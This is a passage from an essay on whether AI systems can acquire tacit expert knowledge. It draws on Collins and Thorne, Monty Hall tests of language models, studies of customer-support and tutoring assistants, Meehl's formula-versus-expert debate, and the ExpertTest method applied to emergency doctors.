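A long lead has a high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser needs a very sudden one. The diagrams did not show how long the leads should be, because people did not yet understand that the length mattered. A builder could copy the frame and get a working laser without knowing why. Polanyi had expected this sort of thing. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes his remark that an apprentice picks up rules that even the master does not explicitly know.

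Builders later understood the effect and could write "keep the leads short". Collins holds that people can make any piece of relational knowledge explicit in this way, but new pieces keep appearing as long as a science advances. If a laboratory discovers ten such tricks a year and writes down ten, it eventually records each one, but the number still unwritten never falls. This matters a great deal for an AI system that must work at the edge of a changing field, and much less for one that builds a forty-year-old laser.

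Collective knowledge is different because the right action depends on what a community currently counts as right. Collins and Thorne point out that a soldier can salute with exactly the same movement every time, but somebody who greets everybody in exactly the same way will sometimes seem rude, foreign or mad. An instruction book could describe every greeting in use today, but readers would still have to judge which one suited the occasion, and the customs would keep changing. Collins thinks people learn such things only through socialisation, that is, by living among those who practise them.

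This is a good reason to doubt that any book of customs could be complete and stay complete, but a weaker reason to think that only socialisation could teach those customs. Collins and Thorne themselves say that neural networks come much closer to being part of human society than earlier AI did, because they learn from so much of what people write to each other.

### Why physicists ignored a paper

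The two authors think that talk is what models still lack. Their main evidence comes from an earlier study, in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor arguing that the field's standard type of detector could not detect the waves. One of the physicists called the paper professionally done, but they all decided not to pursue it.

Collins drew seven reasons from the physicists' answers. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and had not come across this article or anything similar by him. The author had little record of scientific achievement. The same few names kept turning up as authors and in citations. Something about the style was wrong. The paper looked like a typical crank's attack on relativity, a kind of paper physicists had long since stopped taking seriously. Collins added an eighth reason from his own knowledge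 of the field, that the physicists' training had already taught them where to direct their attention.

Collins and Thorne describe these criteria as almost entirely tacit. That seems too strong, since the physicists put seven of them into words when Collins asked. A program could look up how much an author has published and who cites him. The tacit part is how much weight to give each reason and when to make an exception. Collins and Thorne admit that nobody knows how much self-citation is too much, and a fixed limit might rule out their own paper, which cites Collins often. The physicists also made exceptions. When Joseph Weber, a pioneer whom they respected, claimed that his detectors were many times more sensitive than anyone had believed, they considered the claim.

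Experts learn this kind of judgement largely through conversation in small groups, and language models do not take part in those conversations. Collins and Thorne infer that models cannot have this judgement, or do not currently have it. They allow that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone, but object that a filter based on what physicists usually write would also reject every radical new idea. Their argument is based on what models have access to, and the study did not have a model read and assess the fringe paper.

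Collins and Thorne also concede that, now that models can handle speech, they can imagine placing one among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversations, as Collins did for 45 years. They expect that it would still lack a general training in physics, which Collins lacks too, and they worry that nobody could control what a model picked up from unlimited talk. These problems would make it hard to give a model the right upbringing, but they don't show that it could never have one.

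### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested models on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One box contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to the remaining box. She should switch, because her box has a 1/3 chance of containing the car and the remaining box has a 2/3 chance.

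In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall problem were made of glass. It still advised the contestant to switch, even though the contestant could see what was behind them. About a year later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think this was because the model had absorbed online discussion of the glass doors, or its developers had corrected it by hand, and not because it had become better at reasoning. To test this with a version that nobody had discussed, in April 2025 they asked 20 models what the contestant should do if the game took place among the few survivors of an apocalypse.

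All 20 models advised switching to get the car, and none of their answers mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted raised that possibility. A goat gives milk and meat, and there may be no petrol for the car. A contestant who wants a goat should keep her original box, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one. One person had the better idea of taking the goat that the host had just revealed.

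The contrast is striking and concerns Dreyfus's question of which facts in a situation matter, but it is less clear-cut than it looks. Collins and Thorne excluded four of the fourteen people who replied, including two who gave an answer without explaining it and so showed no sign of having thought about goats. Collins had also tried a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, which Collins and Thorne call a puzzle. This result counts against their explanation, because probably no one had discussed that version online.

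Collins and Thorne predict that models will soon solve the apocalypse version too, once people have read about it. If so, later success on this puzzle will not show who is right. A better test would be a hard problem whose solution has never been written down, because they say that models fail on new kinds of questions and match a PhD student at searching the literature but not at original thought.

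### The proofs of autumn 2026

AI systems passed that test in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems in mathematics and related fields that it had given to an unreleased model. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) ranks one of these results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, among the most important.

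The conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknown numbers in clock arithmetic (where counting starts again after a fixed number *p*). It states that even when some choice of numbers satisfies 99% of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on it since about 2009. She reports that the proof depends on a completely new code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks reveal errors. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

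In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

These proofs make out of date the claim that models master the literature but are not capable of original thought. Neither proof was in the literature, and specialists who knew that literature well had failed to produce them. Collins and Thorne accept that machines could contribute to what they call hypernormal sciences, where researchers agree so completely on procedure that progress needs time and resources but no creativity. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but if "hypernormal" covers inventing a code that the leading experts had never thought of, the term no longer distinguishes work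 that needs no creativity.

Mathematicians rely on an unwritten sense of which approaches are promising, and nobody had to put it into rules for the model. The proofs therefore do not support the view that people can write all knowledge down. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* relates this to an old dispute between Polanyi and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Polanyi thought that a person needs some tacit inkling of a solution even to recognise a good problem. Simon replied that it is enough to have a generator that produces candidates and a test for recognising a solution, with rules of thumb to guide the search. Simon was right about the generator and the test in the strongest systems that pair a model with a proof checker. But learned weights guide the search in these systems, and nobody can read them as rules, so in this sense the tacit part of the work is now in the machine.

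The proofs also reverse the order Collins expects, in which knowledge starts as talk among a few experts and later becomes formal writing. The Unique Games proof began as a formal text that Moshkovitz found impossible to read without AI help. She, Subhash Khot (who proposed the conjecture) and several colleagues then spent weeks working it out together, after which she explained it at a whiteboard. People still needed to talk to understand the proof, but not to find it or establish that it was correct. Some mathematicians think understanding is the part that matters. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes one of them, Maksym Radziwiłł, who objects that the purpose of mathematics is to ask why and that the Riemann proof does not answer this at all.

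### Where no proof checker can settle who is right

Lean can check a mathematical proof without being part of a community of mathematicians, but most decisions have no such checker. Georgescu and Narayanamurti call mathematics an apparent exception to their view that discovery needs tacit knowledge, and they attribute its success partly to mathematicians documenting their work unusually well. The checker is probably at least as important. A model trained only on published papers learns little about what does not work, whereas a model with a checker can learn from thousands of its own failed attempts.

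Collins's study of gravitational-wave research describes a case where physicists had no independent way to check whether a detector worked. They could test a new detector by seeing whether it found the waves, but they needed a working detector to know whether there were waves for it to find. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress. When Weber reported signals in the late 1960s and other groups could not find them, that could mean he was wrong or that their detectors were poor. Physicists had to judge whose equipment and competence to trust, and much of what they relied on never appeared in print.

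The critics' case therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Collins and Thorne make. Where the only available test is whether experts agree, and they reach agreement largely in conversation, a model that has read only their publications lacks part of what they rely on. The autumn proofs give no reason to think that a model can do without that part, because Lean checked whether they were correct. But nobody has shown that the model must do badly, and it might infer from the experts' publications much of what they say to each other.

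Many decisions fall between these extremes. The ward software eventually gets feedback, since the patient either gets worse or does not, but it comes a day late and the outcome may be partly due to luck. The physicists who ignored the professor's paper may never learn whether it was right, because somebody would have had to follow it up to find out.

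## The view that models learn unwritten knowledge from examples

The main reply to Ryle, Polanyi and Dreyfus from people who train models is that experts act on what they know even when they cannot explain it, and a model can learn from those actions. The philosophers' arguments concern what people can put into words, but on this view nobody has to put the knowledge into words for a model to learn it. No engineer has written out how to tell one face from another, yet software trained on labelled photographs does it well enough to unlock a phone.

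### From a paradox to a method

In 2014 the American economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the obstacle that tacit knowledge poses to automation. Programmers had to specify each step of a task, so computers took over work whose steps people could list, such as bookkeeping. They made much less progress with the work of managers and professionals, who rely on intuition and persuasion, and of cleaners and cooks, who have to see what is in front of them and adapt to it. Autor concluded that commentators had overestimated how much human work machines would replace.

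The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described how learning from examples got round this obstacle in *Polanyi's Revenge*, a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM. Babies recognise faces and voices long before they can reason much, whereas AI systems played chess and applied experts' rules long before they could recognise a cat. AI systems learned to recognise cats and faces once the internet supplied enough labelled pictures.

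Kambhampati accepts that learning is the right method for such tasks, but he complains that engineers now also use it for things people can already state. One research group trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, although the rules of the puzzle are simple. He has also heard of companies that turn their standard procedures into data so that a model can learn the procedures from that data. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the procedures and insists on working them out by watching colleagues.

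The complaint is partly out of date, because language models now accept a written procedure along with a question. But it sets a sensible limit on the view. If a hospital forbids a drug for patients with a certain allergy, it should give the software that rule rather than hope a model will infer it from old prescriptions.

### How a model finds a rule nobody stated

In an invented example, a baker leaves her dough to rise until it looks right, and can't explain it any better than that. Her assistant notes the temperature of the kitchen and how long she waits: 150 minutes at 18 °C, 130 at 20 °C, 110 at 22 °C and 90 at 24 °C. The average is 120 minutes at 21 °C, so a very small model might predict the time as

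minutes = 120 − *k* × (temperature − 21)

where *k* is the only weight. Training consists of finding the value of *k* that brings the predictions closest to what the baker did. If *k* is 0, the model predicts 120 minutes every day and is wrong by 30, 10, 10 and 30 minutes. Squaring these errors and adding them up gives 2,000. If *k* is 5, the total falls to 500, and if *k* is 10, it falls to 0. At 15 it is back up to 500, so the program settles on 10.

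The model now contains the rule that each extra degree shortens the wait by ten minutes. The baker never stated this rule and may not know it. The model can also apply it to temperatures that aren't in the notes, such as 23 °C, for which it predicts 100 minutes.

The principle is the same in a language model, although its predictions never fit perfectly. Two other points from the example also apply to larger models. The baker goes by the look of the dough and may never think about the temperature, so the model reaches her answer in a different way. It also copies her faults. If she always stops ten minutes too early, so will the model, unless somebody adds labels recording how the bread turned out.

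### What happened in customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant that did have labels for outcomes. They used data from 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company, 1,636 of whom received the assistant. Most agents worked in the Philippines and answered typed questions from small American businesses about matters such as payroll and passwords. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong. The best agents tended to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which took longer at first but made them less likely to spend time on the wrong problem.

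A separate AI company built the assistant on one of OpenAI's GPT models and trained it further on the support chats. The labels recorded whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and the company marked the chats of agents the employer considered top performers. Nobody had to write down what made those agents good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this to asking a language model for an email refusing somebody a pay rise. The model will probably write something professional and conciliatory, although no programmer has defined "conciliatory" for it.

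The assistant suggested replies during a chat and offered links to the company's technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

The company could train only a few agents at a time to use the assistant, so they got it in different months, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The researchers compared the change in each agent's results with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it yet. This accounts for lasting differences between agents and for events that affect everyone, such as the tax season. Managers chose who went first, so some bias is still possible, but the effects were similar in size in a small randomised pilot.

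Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour. The gain was 36% among the fifth of agents with the weakest earlier results. The strongest fifth solved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did at least as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

One would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on the habits of top agents, who would gain little from hearing their own advice. Evidence from the agents' messages also fits this explanation. The researchers used software to turn the messages into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then scored their similarity from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Among agents with the assistant, the similarity between weak and strong agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61. This rise is larger than it may seem, because a strong agent's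 own messages from before and after the change scored only 0.67.

The other finding is that when the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for about three months still finished their chats faster than before they got it. The improvement was clearest among those who had followed its suggestions closely. They seem to have learned something they could use on their own. However, breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

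None of this establishes how much of the benefit came from the top agents' tacit knowledge. The assistant also gave agents links to documents, which are explicit knowledge, and improved their English, which a GPT model could have done without being trained on support chats. The researchers compared agents with and without the assistant. To isolate the effect of what it had learned from the top agents, they would have needed a third group using a model that wasn't trained on the company's chats.

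A later experiment raises a different doubt, about whether higher customer ratings mean that more problems are solved. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer-service agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents worked faster and customers rated them more highly, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Weaker agents again gained most. The top fifth of agents got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way these agents juggled several chats at once. The experiment did not examine where the assistant's knowledge came from.

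An assistant can keep learning after launch. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent who rejects the assistant's suggested reply and writes her own, granting a customer in hardship an approved exception. The company can then use the two logged replies to train the next version to prefer hers.

### A model writes out the experts' method

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Mina Cho and three colleagues made the comparison that the support study lacked. They used 700 typed exchanges, collected by another research team, between maths tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each exchange ends with a mistake by the child. In one, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child answers that he has ten left. The novice tutor called this a good try and awarded a point for answering.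 When later asked for their own reply, an expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

The earlier team had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and condensed what they said into three steps, each with a list of options. A tutor should work out what kind of error the child has made, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is meant to achieve.

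Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges, each with the novice's reply and the expert's, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to write out the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. A typical answer had eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking questions that lead the child to the error, giving an example and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one version without seeing any exchanges and another, based on the exchanges, that was limited to three steps.

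The researchers then tested each version twice. In the first test, GPT-4o used the guidance to reply to 122 mistakes it had not seen. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths each read one version, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first test also for sounding human. The last column of the table gives the experts' average score minus the novices', so a smaller number is better.

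| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the exchanges, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the exchanges, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guidance from the exchanges beat the interview version by 0.246 points in the first test, and in the second it narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more. The guidance that GPT-4o wrote without the exchanges did no better than the interview version. The model had therefore learned something from the experts' replies that it did not already have, or at least had not included without them. One to three exchanges were too few to produce reliable guidance, and beyond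 a certain number, adding more made little difference. The method also needs a capable model. When the researchers repeated the first test with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the interview version scored higher.

These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o wrote the guidance, and in the first test it also wrote and marked the replies, giving its own best replies higher marks than the experts' replies. The main findings held when a model from another company did the marking and when two newer Claude models did everything. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 of the replies. Their agreement with the model was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, where 1 means that they ranked the replies in the same order. No child read any of the replies, so nobody knows which would have taught a child more.

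Novices given the guidance from the exchanges did better than those given the interview version mainly on caring, where they scored 0.82 points higher. The difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The interviewed experts had also mentioned encouragement, but only as one item in a long list of strategies. GPT-4o made it the second step and told tutors to begin their reply with it. About 60% of the novices who read this opened with something like "Good try". Part of the gain may therefore have come from putting familiar advice where a beginner would see it.

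Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o general teaching tips from two university websites. In the first test, replies based on these tips scored about as well overall as those based on the exchanges, but 0.4 and 0.6 points lower for usefulness. This difference is the study's best evidence that the model had learned something specific to correcting arithmetic from the exchanges, and not only how to be polite.

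Mistakes in this task also did little harm. A clumsy reply about cookies wastes a minute or two of a child's time, and the tutor can try again. An average improvement of half a point is useful there, but it would not be enough for a hospital that needed to know how bad the worst replies were.

The study gives some support to both sides of the dispute over codification. The experts left things out in their interviews, as Polanyi would have expected. But what the model learned from their behaviour ended up as eight short instructions in English, so this part of their knowledge could be written down, although someone other than the experts had to do it.

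### The bricklayer's hand

People can do this kind of writing too, if they have examples to watch. Monumental, a Dutch company that makes bricklaying robots, began by interviewing bricklayers. According to La Nación's *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana*, published in July 2026, the answers were often frustratingly vague, such as "I've always done it like that". The company then studied hours of video and noticed that bricklayers vibrate the hand slightly as they press a brick into the mortar. This helps the mortar get into the brick's pores and makes the bond stronger. The company designed its robots to repeat the movement.

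In Collins's terms, the movement was somatic tacit knowledge. The bricklayers displayed it every time they laid a brick, so the company did not have to rely on their descriptions. Once the company had identified the movement, it could describe it and build it into the machine like any other engineering specification, so the robots did not learn it directly from the video.

### What has to be true for this to work

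A model can learn tacit knowledge from behaviour only if somebody has recorded the behaviour, the records show what prompted it, and new cases resemble the recorded ones. The work of the bricklayers, the support agents and the tutors met all three conditions.

A record of results is often not enough for a model to learn a skill. La Nación points out that a brick wall is a product of the bricklayers' skill, but looking at thousands of walls would not reveal the best way to build one. Support chats are unusually easy to learn from because the work is typing, and the company stores what people type. Much other work leaves no such record, and even a very intrusive camera would miss the reasoning behind a judgement.

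Workers can also decide what to let an employer record. Ekelhart and colleagues see the support study as an example of skilled workers' know-how becoming a resource for the whole organisation, and they warn that people who expect an employer to use their contributions against them start withholding knowledge. La Nación describes an experiment in which Danielle Li, one of the economists behind the support study, and her co-authors offered to buy people's survey data. Those who had first watched a video about how such data can train AI were less willing to sell.

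The supply of good examples may shrink even if nobody hides anything. In the support study, top agents followed more and more of the assistant's suggestions, although this made their chats slightly worse. If they stop working out their own answers, the next version of the assistant will have fewer of those answers to learn from.

The requirement that the data show what prompted the behaviour is easy to meet when the expert and the model see the same thing. A support agent, for example, knows the customer mainly through the chat, which the model also reads. Even in tutoring, though, Cho and colleagues had to set aside 158 of their 280 test exchanges because the last few messages did not make clear which problem the child was trying to solve. If the baker waits longer for wholemeal dough but her assistant records only the temperature, some of her waiting times will seem arbitrary.

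Finally, a rule that fits the old cases can fail badly on a new one. At 35 °C, the baker's formula gives a rising time of minus 20 minutes. Such surprises are uncommon in customer support because the work is repetitive, with 16 topics accounting for more than 90% of the chats. The assistant shortened chats about the most common problems by about 10%, moderately rare problems by 14%, and the rarest by 11%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents needed little help with the common problems, and that the model had too few examples of the rarest to learn from.

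The assistant's makers had designed it to produce no output when it had too little training data for a situation. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the software can detect that a case is unfamiliar, and the chart of the man with the hip operation looked like thousands of others.

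## The view that unspoken expertise is often error, and a test of it

A model that learns from experts also learns their mistakes, as the baker's model would if she always stopped the dough too early. This is the main concern of the sceptics, a group of psychologists who regard much unspoken expertise as error. Their evidence, from more than a hundred comparisons between experts and simple formulas, is hard to dismiss. But it mostly concerns how often experts are right, and an expert who is right less often than a formula can still know something that is missing from the formula's inputs.

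### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed the dispute in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. It compares predictions that experts make by thinking over the facts about a person with predictions from a formula, which gives the same answer whoever applies it to those facts. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. In every one, the formula did at least as well as the experts, although many of the formulas were not the best possible.

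Later research gave much the same result. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the studies of human health and behaviour available by then. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts, and they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl says that the experts did better in no more than 5% of 136 studies. Many of the rest were close to a tie, but the formula is still preferable in those cases because it costs almost nothing to run.

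One well-known formula, by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, uses a personality questionnaire to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. It adds three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracts two others, and a result of 45 or more indicates psychosis. The formula was right about 70% of the time. Twenty-nine psychologists and trainees who studied the same scores averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

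In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl explained why such a crude sum can outperform experts. A formula always produces the same result from the same facts, whereas an expert's answer may depend on whether she is tired or what she saw just before. Judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team had unexpectedly lost. Experts may also give weight to facts unrelated to the outcome, and keep doing so because they never learn what happened to the people they judged.

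These results count against the view that experts combine facts in a subtle way that no formula could match. The formulas usually did at least as well without that subtlety. Grove and colleagues also found that experts did worse relative to the formulas when the facts included an interview. That is surprising if tacit knowledge is valuable, because an interview gives an expert impressions that no form records.

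But people had to collect the facts that went into the formulas. In one early study of psychiatric patients, those facts were themselves rather vague impressions, of the kind that psychiatric staff form every day. Later reviews concluded that people are good at gathering information but much worse at combining it. The sceptics therefore have a strong case against experts' skill in weighing facts but a weaker one against their skill in noticing them, and the nurse on the ward needed both skills.

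### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula based on age, academic subject and personality gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who hears this should abandon the 90% estimate. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are so rare.

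The sceptics accept this, but Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many "broken legs", or exceptions to it. In an invented example, a formula is right about 90 patients out of 100. A doctor overrules it on 20 of the 100, but the formula was wrong about only 5 of those 20. She corrects 5 mistakes and makes 15 new ones, so the number of correct answers falls from 90 to 80.

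Her doubts were still informative. The formula was wrong for 5 of the 20 patients she picked out (25%) but only 5 of the other 80 (about 6%). The hospital would lose accuracy if it let her decide, but it could use her doubt as a reason to order a test. That is roughly what happened on the ward, where the nurse's worry led to a blood test.

### When an intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions were often excellent. They set out to find where they disagreed, and it was much less than they had expected. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that signs a person can observe are reliably associated with particular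 outcomes. The person must also have had the chance to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition deserves trust, because people feel confident in irregular environments too.

In one of their examples, which resembles the case on the ward, nurses who looked after premature babies could detect serious infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Interviewers asked them to recall particular cases, as in the critical decision method, and identified a range of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. By contrast, someone who forecasts politics decades ahead works in an irregular environment and learns the result too late to improve.

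Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

The nurse who brought the tea meets the two conditions fairly well. Infection changes how people behave, and she usually learns within a day or two whether a patient who worried her was ill. She may hear less about patients who did not worry her but fell ill on someone else's shift.

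These conditions help to show whether an expert could have learned something real. A model can also learn from a regular environment, so researchers have to compare the expert's decisions with the model's inputs to find out whether a particular model lacks that knowledge.

### A worse predictor who knows more

Comparing how often the two are right is not enough. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an example in which the expert knows more than a model and still predicts worse. Let *Y* be how ill a patient becomes, *X* what the chart shows, and *U* something that only a person at the bedside can see. Then

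*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

where *X* is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2, *U* is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the noise is random with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model receives only *X*, so the best it can do is predict *X*. The expert observes both *X* and *U* but uses them crudely. She counts each as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, adds the two, and is also a little inconsistent, which adds noise of her own.

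If a patient has *X* = 0.4 and *U* = 0.5, the true value of *Y*, ignoring noise, is 0.9. The model predicts 0.4, which is 0.5 too low. The expert predicts 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1.1 too high, although she was right that the signs at the bedside were bad.

Over many patients, the model's average squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Even the best possible correction to the scale of her predictions lowers her error only to 1.92. A hospital that went by accuracy would choose the model and dismiss her opinion.

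Suppose a second expert ignores *U* and predicts only +1 or −1 from the chart, with the same amount of inconsistency. This expert's average squared error is also 2.67, because the first expert's crude use of *U* adds exactly as much error as ignoring it. Accuracy alone therefore can't show which expert knows something the model lacks. A hospital can tell them apart by combining each expert's predictions with the chart. The best simple combination with the first expert's predictions lowers the model's error from 1.33 to about 1.21, while the second expert's predictions do not lower it at all.

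### Swapping decisions between identical patients

Alur and colleagues designed a test, ExpertTest, that uses only past records to tell such experts apart. Its null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may contradict, is that the patient's outcome *Y* is independent of the expert's prediction *Ŷ*, given the chart data *X*. This means that someone who knows what is on the chart can learn nothing more about what will happen to the patient from the expert's prediction.

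If two patients have identical charts, any model that uses only the chart must give them the same risk. An expert who correctly picks which of the two will get worse may have been lucky, but if she does this in pair after pair, she must be using something that is not on the chart. The test has six steps.

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as nearly identical as possible.
2. Add up the loss from the experts' real decisions, for example the number of mistakes.
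3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions and leave the outcomes where they are.
4. Add up the loss again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 1,000.
6. Count how often the shuffled decisions did better than the real ones, splitting ties at random. If this happened in no more than, say, 5% of the repetitions, reject the null hypothesis.

The coin toss works because, if the null hypothesis is true, two patients with the same chart are interchangeable, and the expert was just as likely to make the two decisions the other way round. The percentage in step 6 is therefore approximately the chance that an expert with no extra information would have done as well as this one did. The test doesn't require knowing how she thinks or choosing a particular model to compare her with.

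Alur and colleagues tried the test on simulated data from the example with *X* and *U*. With 1,000 patients and 100 pairs, the test detected the expert's extra information in 94% of the simulations. When they also supplied *U* as an input, so that she had no extra information, it gave a false alarm in 3%.

The test can be badly wrong if the paired cases are not similar enough. In another simulation, the expert had no extra information and each case had three inputs. When the researchers paired all 500 cases, the test gave a false alarm every time. Many pairs then contained two rather different cases, and the expert got credit for responding to differences that a model could also have used.

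Small samples cause the opposite error. In a simulation with 200 cases, the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting the expert's information only once the expert chose correctly in about three pairs out of four. If a hospital runs the test on a few hundred records and detects no such information, its doctors may still be contributing some.

### Doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues then applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to one of three emergency departments between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Emergency doctors must admit each patient or send them home. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which has nine inputs: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, fainting, black stools, liver disease, heart failure and sex. The score runs from 0 to 23, and under the guidelines anyone who scores 0 or 1 is safe to send home.

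The researchers counted a case as serious if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of the cases were serious. The table compares the doctors' decisions with the simple rule of admitting everyone whose score is above a threshold.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
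|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule is to admit only patients who score above 7, which is right for 79% of patients, against 55% for the doctors. But this rule would be dangerous. Among 1,000 such patients, about 420 are serious cases, and the rule would send roughly 113 of those home, while the doctors would send home about 4. The doctors are less accurate because they admit many people to be safe. But a more cautious rule, admitting everyone who scores above 1, catches nearly as many serious cases as the doctors do and fills fewer beds, as Meehl would have expected.

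ExpertTest, however, found evidence that the doctors used information beyond the nine inputs. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair made no difference in 956 pairs, because the doctors had made the same decision about both patients or both had the same outcome. Swapping made the result worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, a swap would have been equally likely to help or hurt in each of these 44 pairs, and a result at least this good for the doctors would occur by chance less than once in ten billion times.

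The count does not depend on how much worse it is to miss a serious case than to admit someone unnecessarily. Each harmful swap sends home a patient who needed to stay and admits one who did not, so it adds one mistake of each kind.

The doctors therefore had information that the score lacked, but the test doesn't show what it was. They may have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include these drugs, and the hospital's records may not list them if the patient has seldom seen a doctor. This knowledge would be explicit, and a hospital could add it to the score as a tenth input. The doctors may also have reacted to something in a patient's appearance that they would have struggled to describe.

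The test also cannot detect skill in weighing the nine inputs. However subtle that skill was, it would lead to the same decision about two patients with identical inputs, apart from chance. The test detects unrecorded information, together with enough skill to use it.

Some of the doctors' success may come from their decisions affecting the outcomes they were judged on. The test assumes that this does not happen, so the typhoid doctor would have passed it by infecting the patients he picked. The problem is smaller in the bleeding study, because a specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. But only patients in hospital could receive that treatment, so someone whose bleeding stopped at home counted as a mild case even if a specialist would have treated him had he been admitted. This could make the emergency doctors appear better informed than they were.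 The researchers also could not see whether a patient who had gone home later went to a hospital outside the group.

### Cases that no model can tell apart

Identical patients are hard to find. Even with nine inputs that take only a few values each, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Chest X-rays are in practice never identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore used algorithmically indistinguishable cases instead, meaning cases that no model in a chosen class can usefully tell apart.

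The class might contain every model that a hospital could realistically use. A group of cases is indistinguishable if, for every model *f* in the class,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α

within the group. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when there is no such tendency. The number α is a small tolerance. Knowing which group a patient belongs to may say a great deal about the risk, but within the group the models have almost nothing to add.

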